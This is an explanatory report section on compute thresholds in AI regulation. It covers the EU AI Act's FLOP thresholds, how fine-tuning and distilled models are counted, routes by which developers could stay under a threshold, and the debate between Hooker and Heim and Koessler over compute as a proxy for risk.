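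### What EU law counts

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The total is cumulative. Under Recital 111, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, it includes the compute used for methods meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The developer of the 7-billion-parameter student above would therefore have to count the compute used to generate the text as well as to train the model. Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing in the Act about the compute used to train the teacher.

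The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. A model usually qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and its training data in one number that developers can easily estimate, but called it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually capable model below 10^23 can fall inside it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

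Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the European Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pretraining run onwards, unless another company significantly modifies it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it then has to document only its own changes. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it is not, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

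Whether Thomson exceeds a third of its base model's compute depends on how many tokens Alibaba used to train the base model, and that number is missing. If Alibaba used 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and Thomson's 4.6 × 10^23 is below it. If it used 10 trillion, the limit is 3.4 × 10^23, and Thomson exceeds it. Under the fallback for models without systemic risk, the limit is 3.3 × 10^22, and Thomson's compute is about 14 times that. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model falls well short of the systemic-risk tier, but they compare only their own added compute with 10^25 FLOP.

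Small modifications can also change a model a great deal. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute has quickly had a material effect on capabilities. In developing Thomson, for example, the team adjusted Qwen3.5's values with only 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP before the main training. The resulting model, Snowdon, scored 74.6 on long-context tests, up from 53.0, and 56.3 on a benchmark of legal agent tasks, down from 70.6.

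The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold did not change in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not include it among the changes made by the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had reported, from an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

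A May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered any model likely to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This definition resembles a compute-equivalent gain, and it would have covered efficient models without a yearly update to the threshold. It would also have required developers to predict benchmark scores across architectures. The legislature dropped the wording from the final bill, which the governor vetoed.

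### Four ways to stay under a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer could build a frontier-level model without crossing a compute threshold. Their reading of EU law predates the Commission's guidelines.

| Route | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute | Counted under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trains an existing model further | no single figure | probably |
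| Model reuse | trains a new model with the help of an older one, as in distillation | up to about 10× | not addressed |
| Model expansion | adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger one | 20–76% | yes, if the sum passes the line |
| Extra inference compute | spends more compute on each answer | about 100× for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | no |

The largest gap in the rules concerns reused models. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the EU line to 10^24 FLOP for reused models. Under the first rule, regulators would only need to know whether the teacher is above the threshold, but they would have to check unreleased models to find out. The second rule relies on the weakly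 supported estimate that reuse cuts training compute by 10×.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that American regulators count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest reliable improvement, and with a scaling exponent of 0.15, such a fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute. This calculation ignores the loss floor, the level below which more compute cannot reduce the loss. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a 2% fall from Chinchilla's loss would take about five times the compute, and 14% more compute would lower the loss by only about 0.2%. Further training on general text would therefore need far more than 15% of the original compute to count as a real improvement. No fixed percentage can fit both this case and training on selected data, which can take much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves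 cite a method that greatly improved results on later tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected to compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to the summary in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that laws relying on this relation are shortsighted. She also argues that much of a model's capability comes from how people use it after training. Many improvements, she writes, are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP".

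In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy, but they want regulators to use a compute threshold as an inexpensive first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Compute rises with capability, developers can measure it before a model is finished, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler argue that the safeguards developers need should then depend on tests of those models, not on their FLOP totals.

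Hooker's claim that the relation between compute and capability is unstable depends partly on the evidence about architecture. If every new architecture brought a constant gain, as hybrids roughly seem to, regulators could measure that gain and lower the compute threshold to match. They could not use a single factor if the gain grew with scale, as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM does and that of mixture-of-experts models perhaps does. Her points about inference, data and distillation would hold even if architecture had no effect.

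Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is easy to measure hardly depends on architecture, as long as the person counting uses the right rule for each design. Their claim that a compute filter will catch the most capable models does depend on architecture. A weak model above the threshold, such as a text diffusion model that needs several times the usual compute, has to go through some unnecessary testing. Missing a strong model below the threshold is more serious, because that model may get no official scrutiny. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched Llama 3.1-405B on MMLU with about a third of the compute that the EU threshold specifies.

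Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that enough compute should always place a model under stricter rules, but that a low total should not exempt it. The AI Act already allows something similar, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other criteria. But developers have to notify the Commission only about models above that threshold, so the Commission would have to find out in some other way how capable a model below it is.
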